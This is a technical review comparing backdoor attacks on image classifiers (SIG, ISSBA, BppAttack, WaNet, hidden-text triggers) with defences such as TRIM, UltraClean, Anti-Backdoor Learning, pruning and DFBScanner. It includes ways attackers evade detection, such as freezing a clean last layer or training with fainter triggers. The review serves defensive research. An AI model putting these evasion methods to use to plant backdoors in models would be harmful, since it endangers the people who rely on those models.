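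WaNet's trigger is almost perfectly detectable with one study's detector and almost undetectable with another's. WaNet warps the image, which moves pixels and fills the gaps by averaging neighbours, so it may remove fine detail, whereas most triggers add it. Whether a detector can detect this loss of detail probably depends on the altered copies in its training set and on how strongly each team warped its images.

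## Defences that do not assume a patch (2021–2026)

A frequency detector flags suspicious images but leaves the backdoor in the model. Other defences try to destroy the trigger in an image, keep the network from learning it, or remove the backdoor from a trained model. Most of these should in principle work on a trigger of any shape, so they allow a fairer comparison between faint triggers and visible patches.

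### Erasing a trigger from incoming images

A defender can completely remove text hidden in the lowest bits by setting those bits to 0 in every pixel value. Clearing the last bit turns both 138 and 139 into 138, for example, so an image with the text becomes identical to the same image without it. Li's 500-character text also uses the second-lowest bit, so the defender has to clear two bits. Clearing both changes no value by more than three levels, which should hardly affect accuracy.

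Ordinary rounding can enlarge a small change instead of removing it. If the defender rounds pixel values to the nearest multiple of 10, 134 becomes 130 and 135 becomes 140, so a one-level change grows to ten levels. This happens in one out of five pairs of values that differ only in the last bit. On average, the hidden text then shifts a pixel value by a full level, compared with half a level without rounding.

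Adding noise is also a weaker defence than it seems. Noise of one level would make the text unreadable, but the classifier probably responds to the text's average shift, which random noise barely changes. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 28 levels to match the shift from one full bit plane on a 32×32 colour image, giving a PSNR of only 19 dB. A backdoor that the network has barely learned might fail with less noise.

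Blurring affects fine patterns most. If the defender replaces each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, a sine with f waves across m pixels keeps (1 + 2·cos(2πf/m))/3 of its strength. The table's figures for the text are based on the assumption that its bits behave like random signs.

| Pattern | Strength left after 3×3 averaging |
|---|---|
| SIG, six waves across 32 pixels | 59% |
| SIG, six waves across 224 pixels | 99% |
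| Chessboard of single pixels | 11% |
| Text in the last bit | about 11% |

JPEG compression should have a similar effect. It applies the DCT to 8×8-pixel blocks and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. At medium quality, the standard steps for brightness range from 10 to 121 and are mostly larger at high frequencies. SIG's stripes at Δ = 20 should survive, because they have an ℓ2 length of about 113 levels in each block, mostly in a few coefficients with steps of 10 to 24. The text's average shift adds only about half a level to each of the 64 coefficients, and at high frequencies most coefficients round to zero with or without it.

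ISSBA's noise is far too large for bit clearing to remove. If its encoder was trained with simulated distortions, as *StegaStamp*'s was, none of these treatments should reliably stop it.

The experimental results from Yue's team match the calculations for blur. Blurring disabled their high-frequency trigger but barely affected the lowest-frequency one, and it greatly reduced benign accuracy. The faintest trigger is therefore the easiest to erase, while a smooth sine survives treatments that harm the classifier.

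### Repainting suspicious regions

Blurring damages the whole image, whereas Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, repaint only the regions that seem to control the prediction. Their method, TRIM, needs only the model's outputs. One program divides the image into regions, and another replaces one region at a time with plausible content. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region. It then repaints all marked regions together and runs the classifier again. Removing the main object would also change the label, so TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image.

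On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the success of a blended trigger from 100% to 6.1%, while benign accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.9%. Against the Input-Aware attack, success fell from 98.1% to 16.3% and accuracy from 90.6% to 86.0%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute the weaker second result to triggers that vary between images and are harder to isolate.

These results may not carry over to SIG. If TRIM repaints a quarter of a striped image, three quarters of the stripes remain. A backdoor that responds to weakened triggers would still give the target label, so TRIM would mark nothing. ISSBA and text spread over the whole image pose the same problem. The blended trigger result may not be a counterexample, because the paper gives the trigger size in that comparison as 3×3 pixels. Its "Blended" attack may therefore be a small transparent patch rather than a picture laid over the whole image.

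TRIM can also be slow. Its high-quality repainting program takes 5.9 seconds per reconstruction, and a photograph from the paper's ImageNet subset has about 50 candidate regions. A simpler program takes 0.02 seconds. TRIM stores its results for regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 images it repainted only 10% of the candidates on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the ImageNet subset.

### Multiplying the pixel values

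SCALE-UP, one of the 32 defences collected in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also needs only the model's predictions. It multiplies every pixel value by 2, 3 and so on, caps the results at 255, and counts how many of these copies keep the label predicted for the original image. A clean image soon looks overexposed and tends to change class, but the label should stay the same if a trigger controls the prediction.

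Doubling an image's pixel values turns a sine with an amplitude of 20 levels into one of 40. Barni's team found that stronger stripes at test time usually work better, so doubling should expose the sine, at least in dark pictures. In bright pictures, doubling clips every value above 127 to 255, which flattens the stripes along with the picture.

The same limit applies to the hidden text. Doubling pixel values of 50 and 51 gives 100 and 102, so the difference grows in proportion to the rest of the image, but 138 and 139 both become 255, the maximum. Multiplication preserves a trigger's strength relative to the image, so faintness alone does not hide it from SCALE-UP. The number of pixels that stay below the maximum matters more.

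### Using denoised copies to filter the training data

A buyer of data can compare images with denoised copies before training the final model. In Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, the defender first trains a model f on the suspect data. The defender then makes two denoised copies of each image x. One copy, x₁, comes from non-local means, which averages pixels with similar surroundings, and the other, x₂, from a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. The image's score is

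s = ‖f(x) − f(x₁)‖₁ + ‖f(x) − f(x₂)‖₁

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The defender discards the images with the highest scores and retrains on the rest.

The score suits attacks that change the labels of poisoned images. If denoising destroys the trigger on a truck labelled "cat", the model's prediction changes to "truck" and the score jumps. A correctly labelled cat image with a sinusoidal trigger still looks like a cat after denoising, so its score may barely change. The filters also leave much of the sine in place. On a plain background 32 pixels wide, a 3×3 median filter would keep about three quarters of the sine's strength.

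The results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, UltraClean discarded 30% of the images, including 94% of those with a patch, 97% of those with a blended cartoon and 99.8% of those with blended random noise. All three attacks then succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, and accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. Zhao and Lao tested SIG on part of GTSRB, adding stripes (Δ = 20) to 148 of the 4,772 training images.

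| Images discarded | Striped images caught | Benign accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 93.4% | 10.7% |
| 30% | 39.9% | 88.5% | 1.9% |

The filter does barely better than chance here, since discarding 30% of the images at random would catch about 30% of the striped ones. The attack almost disappears even though 89 striped images remain. Zhao and Lao suggest that the images UltraClean removes may matter more for planting the backdoor. The success rate of a weak attack may also vary a lot between training runs, and a comparison with random removal would help to separate the two explanations. The defence lowers accuracy by seven points, and the reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 288 images.

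The test stripes had a strength of 80 levels, or about 13 dB, so this trigger was not faint. Results differed widely between target classes. Zhao and Lao tested the ten classes where SIG worked best and assumed that the defender already knew the target. UltraClean lowered the average success rate from 55% to 24%, but individual results ranged from 0% to 62%. Spectral Signatures lowered the average only to 47%.

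Correct labels alone did not defeat the filter. The label-consistent attack (LC) distorts images so that their content is hard to recognise, then adds a visible patch and keeps the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, UltraClean caught 97.4% of the poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 99.98% to 1.6%. It did worse against smaller distortions. In tests where the defender searched only the target class, the attack succeeded after filtering 1.1% of the time with distortions of up to 32 levels and 23.2% of the time with distortions of up to 8.

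Training directly on denoised images only reduced the patch attack's success rate from 100% to about 90%. Denoising does not correct the false labels, and the network can learn any trace of the patch that the filter leaves behind.

### Catching images that the network learns too fast

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from 2021, relies on networks learning triggers quickly. A white square is a much simpler cue than the shape of a cat, so the loss on images with the square often drops early in training. ABL sets aside a small group of images with the lowest loss, continues training, and then adjusts the weights to increase the loss on that group. This is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target class.

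ISSBA does not weaken this signal. In *BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a benchmark that compares defences under imperfect training data, ABL cut ISSBA's success rate from 99.96% to 0.3% and the BadNets patch's from 94.9% to 1.1%. Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points in both cases.

ABL can be much less effective when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. An earlier version of the paper by Wu's team, *BackdoorBench* (2024), tested ABL against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. None of the 500 images that ABL set aside had the trigger when 5% of the training set was poisoned, but all of them did when 10% was poisoned.

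At a 5% poisoning rate, random selection would have found about 25 poisoned images, so finding none means these images had unusually high losses. The attack's distortions, which make the content harder to learn, probably explain this. At 10%, the attacker has altered all 5,000 images in the target class. The patch then appears on every image in that class and on no others, and the network can learn it very quickly.

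SIG also leaves the labels unchanged, but it doesn't distort the images in the same way. An attacker who adds stripes to the hardest images, as Nguyen's team did, would probably raise those images' losses too.

A very faint trigger could also escape ABL because it is hard to learn. For example, images with Li's shortest text would not have low losses early in training. But ABL is for defenders who run their own training, and an ordinary training run might not plant such a backdoor.

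### Repairing ISSBA and a visible patch

The buyer of a finished model can fine-tune it on clean images, remove neurons or channels that the backdoor seems to use, or do both, as in Fine-Pruning. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) needs no images because it uses only the model's weights to find channels that can amplify small changes by an unusually large amount.

*BackdoorMBTI* compares these repairs on ResNet-18 models. The percentages below are for a version of the training data with some wrong labels.

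| Repair | BadNets: accuracy | BadNets: success | ISSBA: accuracy | ISSBA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 94.9 | 77.9 | 99.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.0 | 3.6 | 78.2 | 2.7 |
| Fine-Pruning | 77.0 | 0.3 | 77.1 | 0.03 |
| CLP | 52.9 | 20.3 | 77.6 | 7.1 |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 48.3 | 0.1 | 49.2 | 1.9 |

ISSBA was no harder to remove than the patch, and CLP worked much better against ISSBA than against the patch. Plain fine-tuning stopped both attacks without reducing accuracy. It also restored the correct label to about 76% of triggered images, compared with 30–39% after Fine-Pruning. The Neural Cleanse repair removed both backdoors but reduced accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

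With noisy training data, ISSBA succeeded 8.6% of the time after Fine-Pruning and BadNets 1.3%, while CLP again did better against ISSBA. In one ISSBA test on ordinary data, Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy from 77.9% to 27.1% and the attack still succeeded 41.1% of the time, so the defence's results depend on more than the trigger.

STRIP was the exception, catching 84% of images with the BadNets patch but only 11% of those with ISSBA's noise. Judging from the reported scores, it also flagged about 13% of clean images in the BadNets test and 5% in the ISSBA test. ISSBA is therefore much harder for STRIP to detect, but its noise is probably too large for faintness to be the reason.

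### What BackdoorBench adds

Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four data sets. They summarise each result with a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in benign accuracy + 1)/2

Both falls are fractions, and negative values count as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that reduces attack success from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 1.

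Most defences scored well against BadNets, but Blend, which blends a picture into the image, remained difficult on all four data sets. BackdoorBench classes Blend, SIG and ISSBA as invisible, but Blend's trigger is typically larger than the BadNets patch when measured by ℓ2 and PSNR.

DER can make SIG look harder to stop than it is. UltraClean cut SIG's success rate from 51.5% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by seven points, which gives a DER of 0.71. Even a perfect defence would have scored only 0.76, because the attack was weak to begin with. For BadNets, a cut from 100% to 0.8% gives 0.99. The final success rates are similar, so a fair comparison of SIG with BadNets needs them as well as the DER.

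Poisoning more images does not always make a backdoor harder to remove. When Wu's team fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the attacks' remaining success typically rose with the poisoning rate, then dropped sharply at higher rates. In their detailed study of the label-consistent attack, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly with 5% of the training set poisoned, but only 92% with 10% poisoned. They argue that fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model fits clean images poorly.

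The clean-label limit probably explains the drop. At 10%, every training image of the target class carries the trigger, so the model may no longer recognise that class without it. Barni's team had described this danger for SIG. Fine-tuning then has to teach the class again from unmarked images, which weakens the model's reliance on the trigger.

SIG shows a related effect with Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances. ANP removed 328 neurons when SIG had altered 5% of the training set and 466 when it had altered 10%. According to *BackdoorBench*, the triggered images still formed one cluster inside the repaired network at 5% but had separated at 10%.

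### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the model

Pruning works best if the defender knows which neurons the trigger affects. Researchers measure the effect on each neuron as its trigger-activated change, the average difference in its activity between triggered and clean images. A defender who bought the model has no triggered images, so *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates this change from clean ones.

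They work with the features h that enter the model's last layer. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s that pushes every clean image into that class when added to its features:

minimise ‖s‖² such that (w_k − w_j)·(h_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

w_k holds the last layer's weights for class k, and the formula omits the layer's bias terms. For each class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a ten-class model has nine constraints. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the true minimum, whereas a gradient search for a trigger in the image is not guaranteed to.

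The method then looks for a class whose vector is unusually short, scoring each length by how many standard deviations it is from the average. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was −1.48 for a clean model and between −2.35 and −2.92 for six backdoored ones. With ten classes, no score can fall below −3, so these classes were extreme outliers.

To repair the model, the defender needs 5% of the training images. The defender adds the target class's vector to the features of these images and fine-tunes the model to give the correct labels despite the added vector. On average, this cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, attack success fell to 0.4% and accuracy fell by three points.

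The study included the faint triggers of WaNet and LIRA, but not SIG, ISSBA or hidden text. The table gives each attack's success rate after the new repair and its average success rate across all nine repairs in the comparison. Before repair, every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, new repair | CIFAR-10, nine repairs | GTSRB, new repair | GTSRB, nine repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
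| Patch | 10.9% | 39% | 6.8% | 67% |
| Blend | 1.7% | 30% | 7.1% | 60% |
| WaNet | 0.5% | 31% | 0.0% | 23% |
| LIRA | 0.1% | 34% | 0.0% | 13% |

On CIFAR-10 the averages were close, but on traffic signs the backdoors with the two faint triggers were far easier to remove. Trigger size may not explain this difference, because the WaNet and LIRA attackers also control training. Still, these results contradict the claim that fainter triggers generally leave backdoors that are harder to remove.

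A network can add up many tiny pixel changes into a large response. This casts doubt on the argument Iwahana and colleagues use to justify their search, that a small trigger must cause a small change in the features. The search doesn't depend on that argument, because it also found the patch. It requires only a target class that is unusually easy to reach in feature space.

The repair also worked well when the method used a randomly chosen class's vector at each step instead of searching for the target class. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.7%, but accuracy dropped to 90.6%, so identifying the target class mainly protects accuracy. The search assumes a single target class, and the team leaves models with several target classes for future work.

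### Reading the last layer in a millisecond

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors without running the model, by examining only the weights and biases of its last layer.

If a trigger adds a change δ to an image's features h, the image reaches target class t only when t beats every other class j:

(w_t − w_j)·(h + δ) + (b_t − b_j) > 0

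Here b is a class's bias, a constant added to its score. Training can satisfy this condition by making w_t point more strongly along δ or by raising b_t. A large δ often leaves the target class with noticeably larger weights, but a small one may change only some of the weights, or the bias. The team's detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines up to 62 measures of each class's weights and bias and compares the result with the average for clean models.

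In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner found 97.2% of the backdoors and flagged 0.95% of the clean models, taking about one millisecond per model. On a larger set, it found the same share but flagged 4.2% of the clean models. An older method that uses only the average weight found 64% of the backdoors in the smaller test.

ISSBA was one of ten attacks in the traffic-sign test and accounted for 72 of the 720 backdoored models. DFBScanner missed seven models, so even if all seven had an ISSBA backdoor, it found at least 90% of the ISSBA models. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for CIFAR-10, where the 21 models it missed out of 180 could include all 18 with an ISSBA backdoor.

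The short running time does not include the preparation, in which the team used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measures and thresholds. A model-sharing site could also look for outliers among its uploaded models. In a test of this approach, DFBScanner found at least 11 of every 12 backdoored models and raised at most one false alarm per data set.

An attacker who controls training can evade DFBScanner by taking the last layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed while planting the backdoor. The detector then found only 11.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. This evasion lowered benign accuracy by two to three points and attack success by eight to nine points, whatever the size of the trigger.

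## Varying a trigger's strength and measuring its traces (2020–2026)

Defence studies usually give each attack one trigger at one strength and use it both to poison the training data and to activate the backdoor. When two attacks then fare differently, the cause could be the trigger's size, its pattern or the attacker's control over training. Keeping the pattern fixed and changing only its strength is more informative. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for seven attacks, including SIG, the blended picture and the BadNets patch.

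### Training at one strength and testing at another

For each attack, Lin's team trained models on triggers of different strengths, then tested each model on the whole range. These are SIG's success rates, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% of the training set poisoned. The trigger's strength determines the PSNR values.

| Sine in training (levels) | PSNR in training (dB) | Test at 10 levels | Test at 14 levels | Test at 20 levels |
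|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35.6 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 31.1 | 66.3 | 86.5 | 96.5 |
| 14 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 86.8 | 98.1 |
| 20 | 25.1 | 19.8 | 58.9 | 96.5 |

A failed attack scores about 10% here, evidently because the test images include some that already belong to the target class.

A stronger test trigger raised the attack's success rate in every row, but a stronger training trigger raised it only up to a point. When the test sine's strength was 10 levels, training at 10 levels gave 66% success and training at 20 levels gave 20%. The drop was larger for the blended cartoon, which at a test blend ratio of 0.1 succeeded 94% of the time after training at 0.07 and failed completely after training at 0.3.

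In a simple model, an image's content gives its true class a lead of m over the target class, and the trigger adds w·T to the target's score, where T is the training strength and w is the weight the network gives the trigger. The backdoor works only if w·T exceeds m, so training leaves w slightly above m/T. Training with a stronger trigger therefore produces a smaller weight. At test strength I, the trigger adds slightly more than m·I/T, so its effect depends on the ratio I/T rather than on its absolute strength.

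How much weaker the trigger can be at test time than in training depends on how far w exceeds the minimum. For the sine trained at 20 levels and the cartoon trained at 0.1 or 0.3, the success rate passed 50% at about two thirds of the training strength. The sine trained at 10 levels needed about 85% of its training strength to pass the same rate.

Lin and colleagues also identified the neurons that the backdoor uses in models backdoored with a patch, and compared their activity on triggered and clean images. The difference grew with the test strength and shrank with the training strength, as the simple model predicts. Flynn's team had found the same rise and fall with training strength in linear models.

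If the training trigger is too weak, the network never learns it, and using a stronger trigger at test time cannot compensate. Training with the 6-level sine gave only 27% success, even when the test sine was more than three times as strong. Weaker training triggers also tended to lower benign accuracy slightly more, though the loss stayed below two percentage points.

SIG did much better on traffic signs than in Barni's tests, with 99% success at a strength of 20 levels in both training and testing, probably because Lin's team changed the labels. That would explain how they could poison 5% of the training set, about 1,764 images, when an average sign class has fewer than half that many. The CIFAR-10 results may also come from a version of SIG with changed labels.

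The pattern held for most other triggers and for seven more network designs, but the tolerance varied. When a square patch was fully opaque in training and 40% opaque in testing, the attack succeeded 25% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 98% of the time on SimpleViT, a much larger network. Xiang's chessboard backdoors were even more tolerant.

Enlarging a patch can weaken its effect. On 128×128 face images, a model trained on an 8-pixel picture of a bomb almost always responded to that picture, but a 24-pixel version had hardly any effect. Lin's team attributes this to the small overlap between the two patches. A sine wave or blended picture avoids this problem because it keeps its position when its strength changes.

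Models trained on two strengths at once responded to a wider range. When half the poisoned images carried a square at 70% opacity and half carried one at 10%, success never fell below 92.8% at any test opacity. The best model trained on a single opacity fell to 10.6%. (The paper's abstract credits the 92.8% to a mix of 100% and 10%, but its results table gives 67.0% for that mix.)

### How strength affects different defences

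Weakening the training trigger made the poisoned images much harder to filter out. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that two methods caught, first with a strong training trigger and then with a weaker one. Each pair of strengths lists the training strength first and the testing strength second.

| Method | Trigger | Strengths before → after | Poisoned images caught | Attack success |
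|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Square (opacity) | 0.9, 0.9 → 0.4, 1.0 | 98.6% → 12.8% | 99.4% → 96.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | Blended picture | 0.3, 0.3 → 0.07, 0.1 | 88.0% → 53.7% | 99.9% → 94.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | SIG (levels) | 18, 18 → 10, 20 | 83.3% → 64.2% | 94.7% → 96.5% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Square (opacity) | 1.0, 1.0 → 0.5, 1.0 | 94.6% → 12.9% | 99.7% → 99.8% |
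| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Blended picture | 0.3, 0.3 → 0.05, 0.2 | 95.0% → 0.3% | 99.9% → 94.1% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | SIG (levels) | 20, 20 → 10, 20 | 75.4% → 11.0% | 96.5% → 96.5% |

In the last row, the pattern, the test trigger and the success rate all stayed the same. Halving the sine's amplitude in training still hid most of the striped images from Anti-Backdoor Learning, probably because the network learned the fainter stripes more slowly. This is direct evidence that faintness can defeat a defence, although a sine of 10 levels, at 31 dB, still changes the image far more than text hidden in the lowest bits.

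A faint training trigger is harder to find in the data but can be easier to find in the finished model. Lin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models trained with the square at nine opacities. For the seven opacities at which the attack worked at least two thirds of the time, the average anomaly index was between 25 and 70, far above the detection threshold of 2. FeatureRE, the search through internal features that Wang, Mei and colleagues developed, flagged the models trained at up to 50% opacity and missed those trained at 60% or more.

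The paper also describes the search as successful at 20% and 30% opacity, where the attack itself failed. This is doubtful for Neural Cleanse, because its average index was close to the threshold (2.1 and 1.8, respectively). The working pattern it recovered is weak evidence, since it searches until it finds one for every class.

A defence called RAB also worked better against weaker training triggers. It trains many models on noisy copies of the data and combines their predictions, and is designed to withstand any trigger below a certain ℓ2 length. With 1,000 models, RAB cut the attack's success by 80% when the training square had 30% opacity. At 50% opacity, strong test triggers still succeeded more than 98% of the time. RAB lowered accuracy on clean images by more than ten percentage points.

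Defences that check incoming images depend on the trigger used at test time instead. In a model trained on a solid square, lowering the square's opacity to 70% at test time reduced attack success from 99.65% to 91.62%. The AUROC of SCALE-UP, which multiplies pixel values and checks whether the label changes, fell from 0.96 to 0.62, and that of STRIP fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

The trigger in this test was weaker than the one used in training, but it was still a plainly visible square, so tiny size does not explain why the defences failed. STRIP blends each image with others, and a trigger already close to the minimum strength may no longer determine how the blended images are classified.

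SCALE-UP's drop is harder to explain. If the square was white, as in the paper's MNIST tests, doubling the pixel values would turn a 70% opaque square into a solid one. The multiplied copies would then be the same for both test triggers, so the drop may be partly due to how the team implemented the defence.

A defence that scores well when the test trigger matches the training trigger can therefore do badly against the same backdoored model when the strengths differ. Researchers should test each model over a range of strengths and report attack success alongside detection, because the attack becomes less reliable if the trigger is weakened too far. When the sine trigger trained at 20 levels was tested at 14, STRIP's AUROC was only 0.55, but the attack succeeded 59% of the time.

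### Moving, covering or replacing the trigger

Cameras and image processing can also shift, cover or recolour a trigger. *Trembling triggers* (2020) measured how such changes affect a backdoored face-recognition network that distinguishes 2,622 people. The trigger, a visible square, succeeded 89% of the time on photographs of those people.

Shifting the square or covering part of it lowered the attack's success rate the most. Covering its upper left or inner part lowered the rate more than removing the same number of pixels at random. Shrinking the square reduced the rate more than enlarging it did, while sharpening or softening it made almost no difference. Higher opacity and contrast raised the success rate, in line with Lin's later results.

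Success varied irregularly with the size of the shift, peaking at multiples of 8 pixels, possibly because of JPEG's 8×8 blocks. The experiments used a single network and a localised trigger, so they provide little evidence of how a sine wave or hidden text would respond to the same changes.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the trigger more. The attacker poisons the training data with one trigger and later uses a family of related triggers absent from that data. The attacker designs all of these triggers on a separate model, without access to the victim's model.

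Their analysis explains when this can work. Suppose that images with the training trigger have average features μ inside the network, and that at μ the target class leads every other class by at least γ. If each class's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the lead over any other class shrinks by at most 2L per unit. The target class therefore still wins at every point closer to μ than

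γ/(2L)

A new trigger works on every image whose features it moves into this region, even if its pixels differ from the original trigger's. The result assumes that the scores change this smoothly, which the attacker cannot check in the victim's model.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned, the training trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time and the new triggers averaged 97.1%. Random variations from the same limited family averaged 75.0%, or 93.5% after Feng and colleagues discarded those with unsuitable features. Variations from outside the family averaged 10.1%, no better than chance.

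This is a problem for a defender who recovers one trigger and blocks only that one. In Feng's tests, defences that cleaned incoming images usually left more of the attack intact than defences that changed the network's features, but changing the features often reduced accuracy more. SCALE-UP also performed close to chance. The triggers have an average PSNR of 24.8 dB and a maximum change of 27 levels, so they are roughly the size of SIG's sine at 20 levels and not especially small.

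### Trigger sizes on a common scale

Differences in image size make triggers harder to compare. An ISSBA image of 224×224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its trigger has a larger ℓ2 length even if each value changes by the same amount. The root mean square (RMS) change avoids this problem for triggers that cover the whole image. The table includes the corner patch for comparison.

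| Trigger | Image size | Maximum change (levels) | RMS change (levels) | PSNR (dB) | Maximum change and PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSB, 500-character text | 32×32 | 3 | 1.0 | 47.7 | computed |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 5 | 2.4 | 40.5 | reported |
| ISSBA, ImageNet | 224×224 | 83 | 11 | 27.2 | reported |
| Corner patch, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 207 | 13 | 25.8 | reported |
| SIG, Δ = 20 | 32×32 | 20 | 14 | 25.1 | computed |
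| Blended picture, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 49 | 23 | 21.0 | reported |

The reported sizes come from Li, Li and colleagues for ISSBA and from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* for the other three. The RMS values follow from the PSNR, or from the formulas for SIG and the hidden text.

Only the hidden text and BppAttack are tiny by every measure in the table. SIG, ISSBA and the blended picture differ from the patch mainly in how they spread the change over the image.

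A trigger can also differ in strength between training and testing, which a single row may not show. Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised pattern, changes pixel values in CIFAR-10 images by up to 16 levels in training and 48 in testing. The PSNR is 24.2 dB in training and 14.9 dB in testing, so a paper that reports only the training images makes the attack look much fainter than it is in testing.

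### Traces inside the model

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli and colleagues, October 2026), the source of most of these sizes, also measured the traces that backdoors leave in the network. It compared ten attacks on four data sets and three network designs. It did not test SIG, ISSBA or text hidden in the lowest bits, so its results apply to those triggers only indirectly.

The team looked for a backdoor's footprint in three places:

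- **The image.** These measures compare an image with and without the trigger, and include the maximum change, PSNR and LPIPS.
- **The features.** These measures test whether triggered and clean images form separate groups inside the network. One of them, the silhouette score, is near 1 if the groups are well separated and near 0 if they overlap.
- **The weights.** One measure is the most that any channel can amplify a change, which the CLP repair also uses. Another is the trigger-activated change, measured here for each channel.

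For each data set, the team ranked all the backdoored models from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. The averages for the ResNet-18 models were:

| Attack | Trigger | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | fewer colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA | patch, with the backdoor written directly into the weights | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
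| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend | blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the image but the second largest in the weights. With 5% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned, its silhouette score was 0.500, almost the same as the visible patch's 0.507. Its trigger-activated change was 8.5, compared with 3.9 for the patch.

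A buyer can calculate a model's largest possible amplification from its weights alone, whereas the other measures require clean images and either the trigger or the poisoned data. At the same poisoning rate, this amplification in the BppAttack models was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of a clean model on all four data sets, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 times for the patch. It varies by about 17% between training runs, which is too little to explain the BppAttack results.

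These traces may come from BppAttack's special training procedure rather than from the trigger's faintness. Grond shows that a fairly faint trigger need not leave large traces in the weights. Its trigger changes CIFAR-10 images by at most 9 levels, and the attacker weakens overly sensitive channels during training.

Tajalli's team calculated rank correlations between measures across 76 models. A correlation of +1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order. Measures of the image agreed well with each other, with an average correlation of +0.66. Their average correlation was −0.11 with measures of the features and −0.24 with measures of the weights.

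The paper interprets the negative numbers as a trade-off, in which attacks that change the image less leave larger traces in the weights. The evidence for this is weak. Models with the same attack are not independent, and when the team accounted for this, the 95% interval for the weights ran from −0.41 to +0.07, which includes zero. The safer conclusion is that a small trigger does not reliably leave small traces in the model.

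The team also ran ten defences on two of the data sets. After adjusting for the data set and the attack's initial success, they found that each defence's results were most closely related to the traces the attack left in the place that defence inspects. A small change to the image was therefore most useful against defences that work with the image. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

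### Why a failed backdoor can look well hidden

A network that never learned the trigger responds to a triggered image almost as it does to a clean one. The features barely change, no channel reacts strongly, and the weights look normal. A perfectly hidden backdoor would give the same measurements, so they are weak evidence of stealth unless the attack also works.

Faint triggers are especially likely to fail. BppAttack's success on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.8% to 69.5% when the poisoning rate dropped from 5% to 2%, while the visible patch still succeeded every time at 0.3%. BppAttack's success also depended on the network's design. At a 5% poisoning rate, it reached 59.5% on a VGG16 and 3.5% on a small vision transformer, which divides the image into tiles and relates them to one another. On the transformer, the patch reached 100% and the blended picture 99%.

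On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that the team reduced to 80×80 pixels, BppAttack succeeded 73.6% of the time with 5% of the images poisoned, and its trigger-activated change was 59.2. With 0.3% poisoned, the attack succeeded only 1.0% of the time, so the much smaller change of 0.39 is not evidence of a well-hidden backdoor.

Lin and colleagues found a similar limit when they ran BppAttack without its special training procedure. On CIFAR-10, rounding colours to five bits produced no working backdoor, while rounding to three bits, which moves values by up to about 18 levels, gave 86% success. On 128×128 face images, rounding to five bits gave 87% success, compared with about 28% for a failed attack. The team poisoned twice the share of images in the face test, but the larger image size probably helped too.

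Some backdoors leave small footprints and still work. Tajalli's team repeated its comparison without the 15 models whose attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Raising the minimum success rate to 80% left only one model each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so the team trained both attacks 14 more times.

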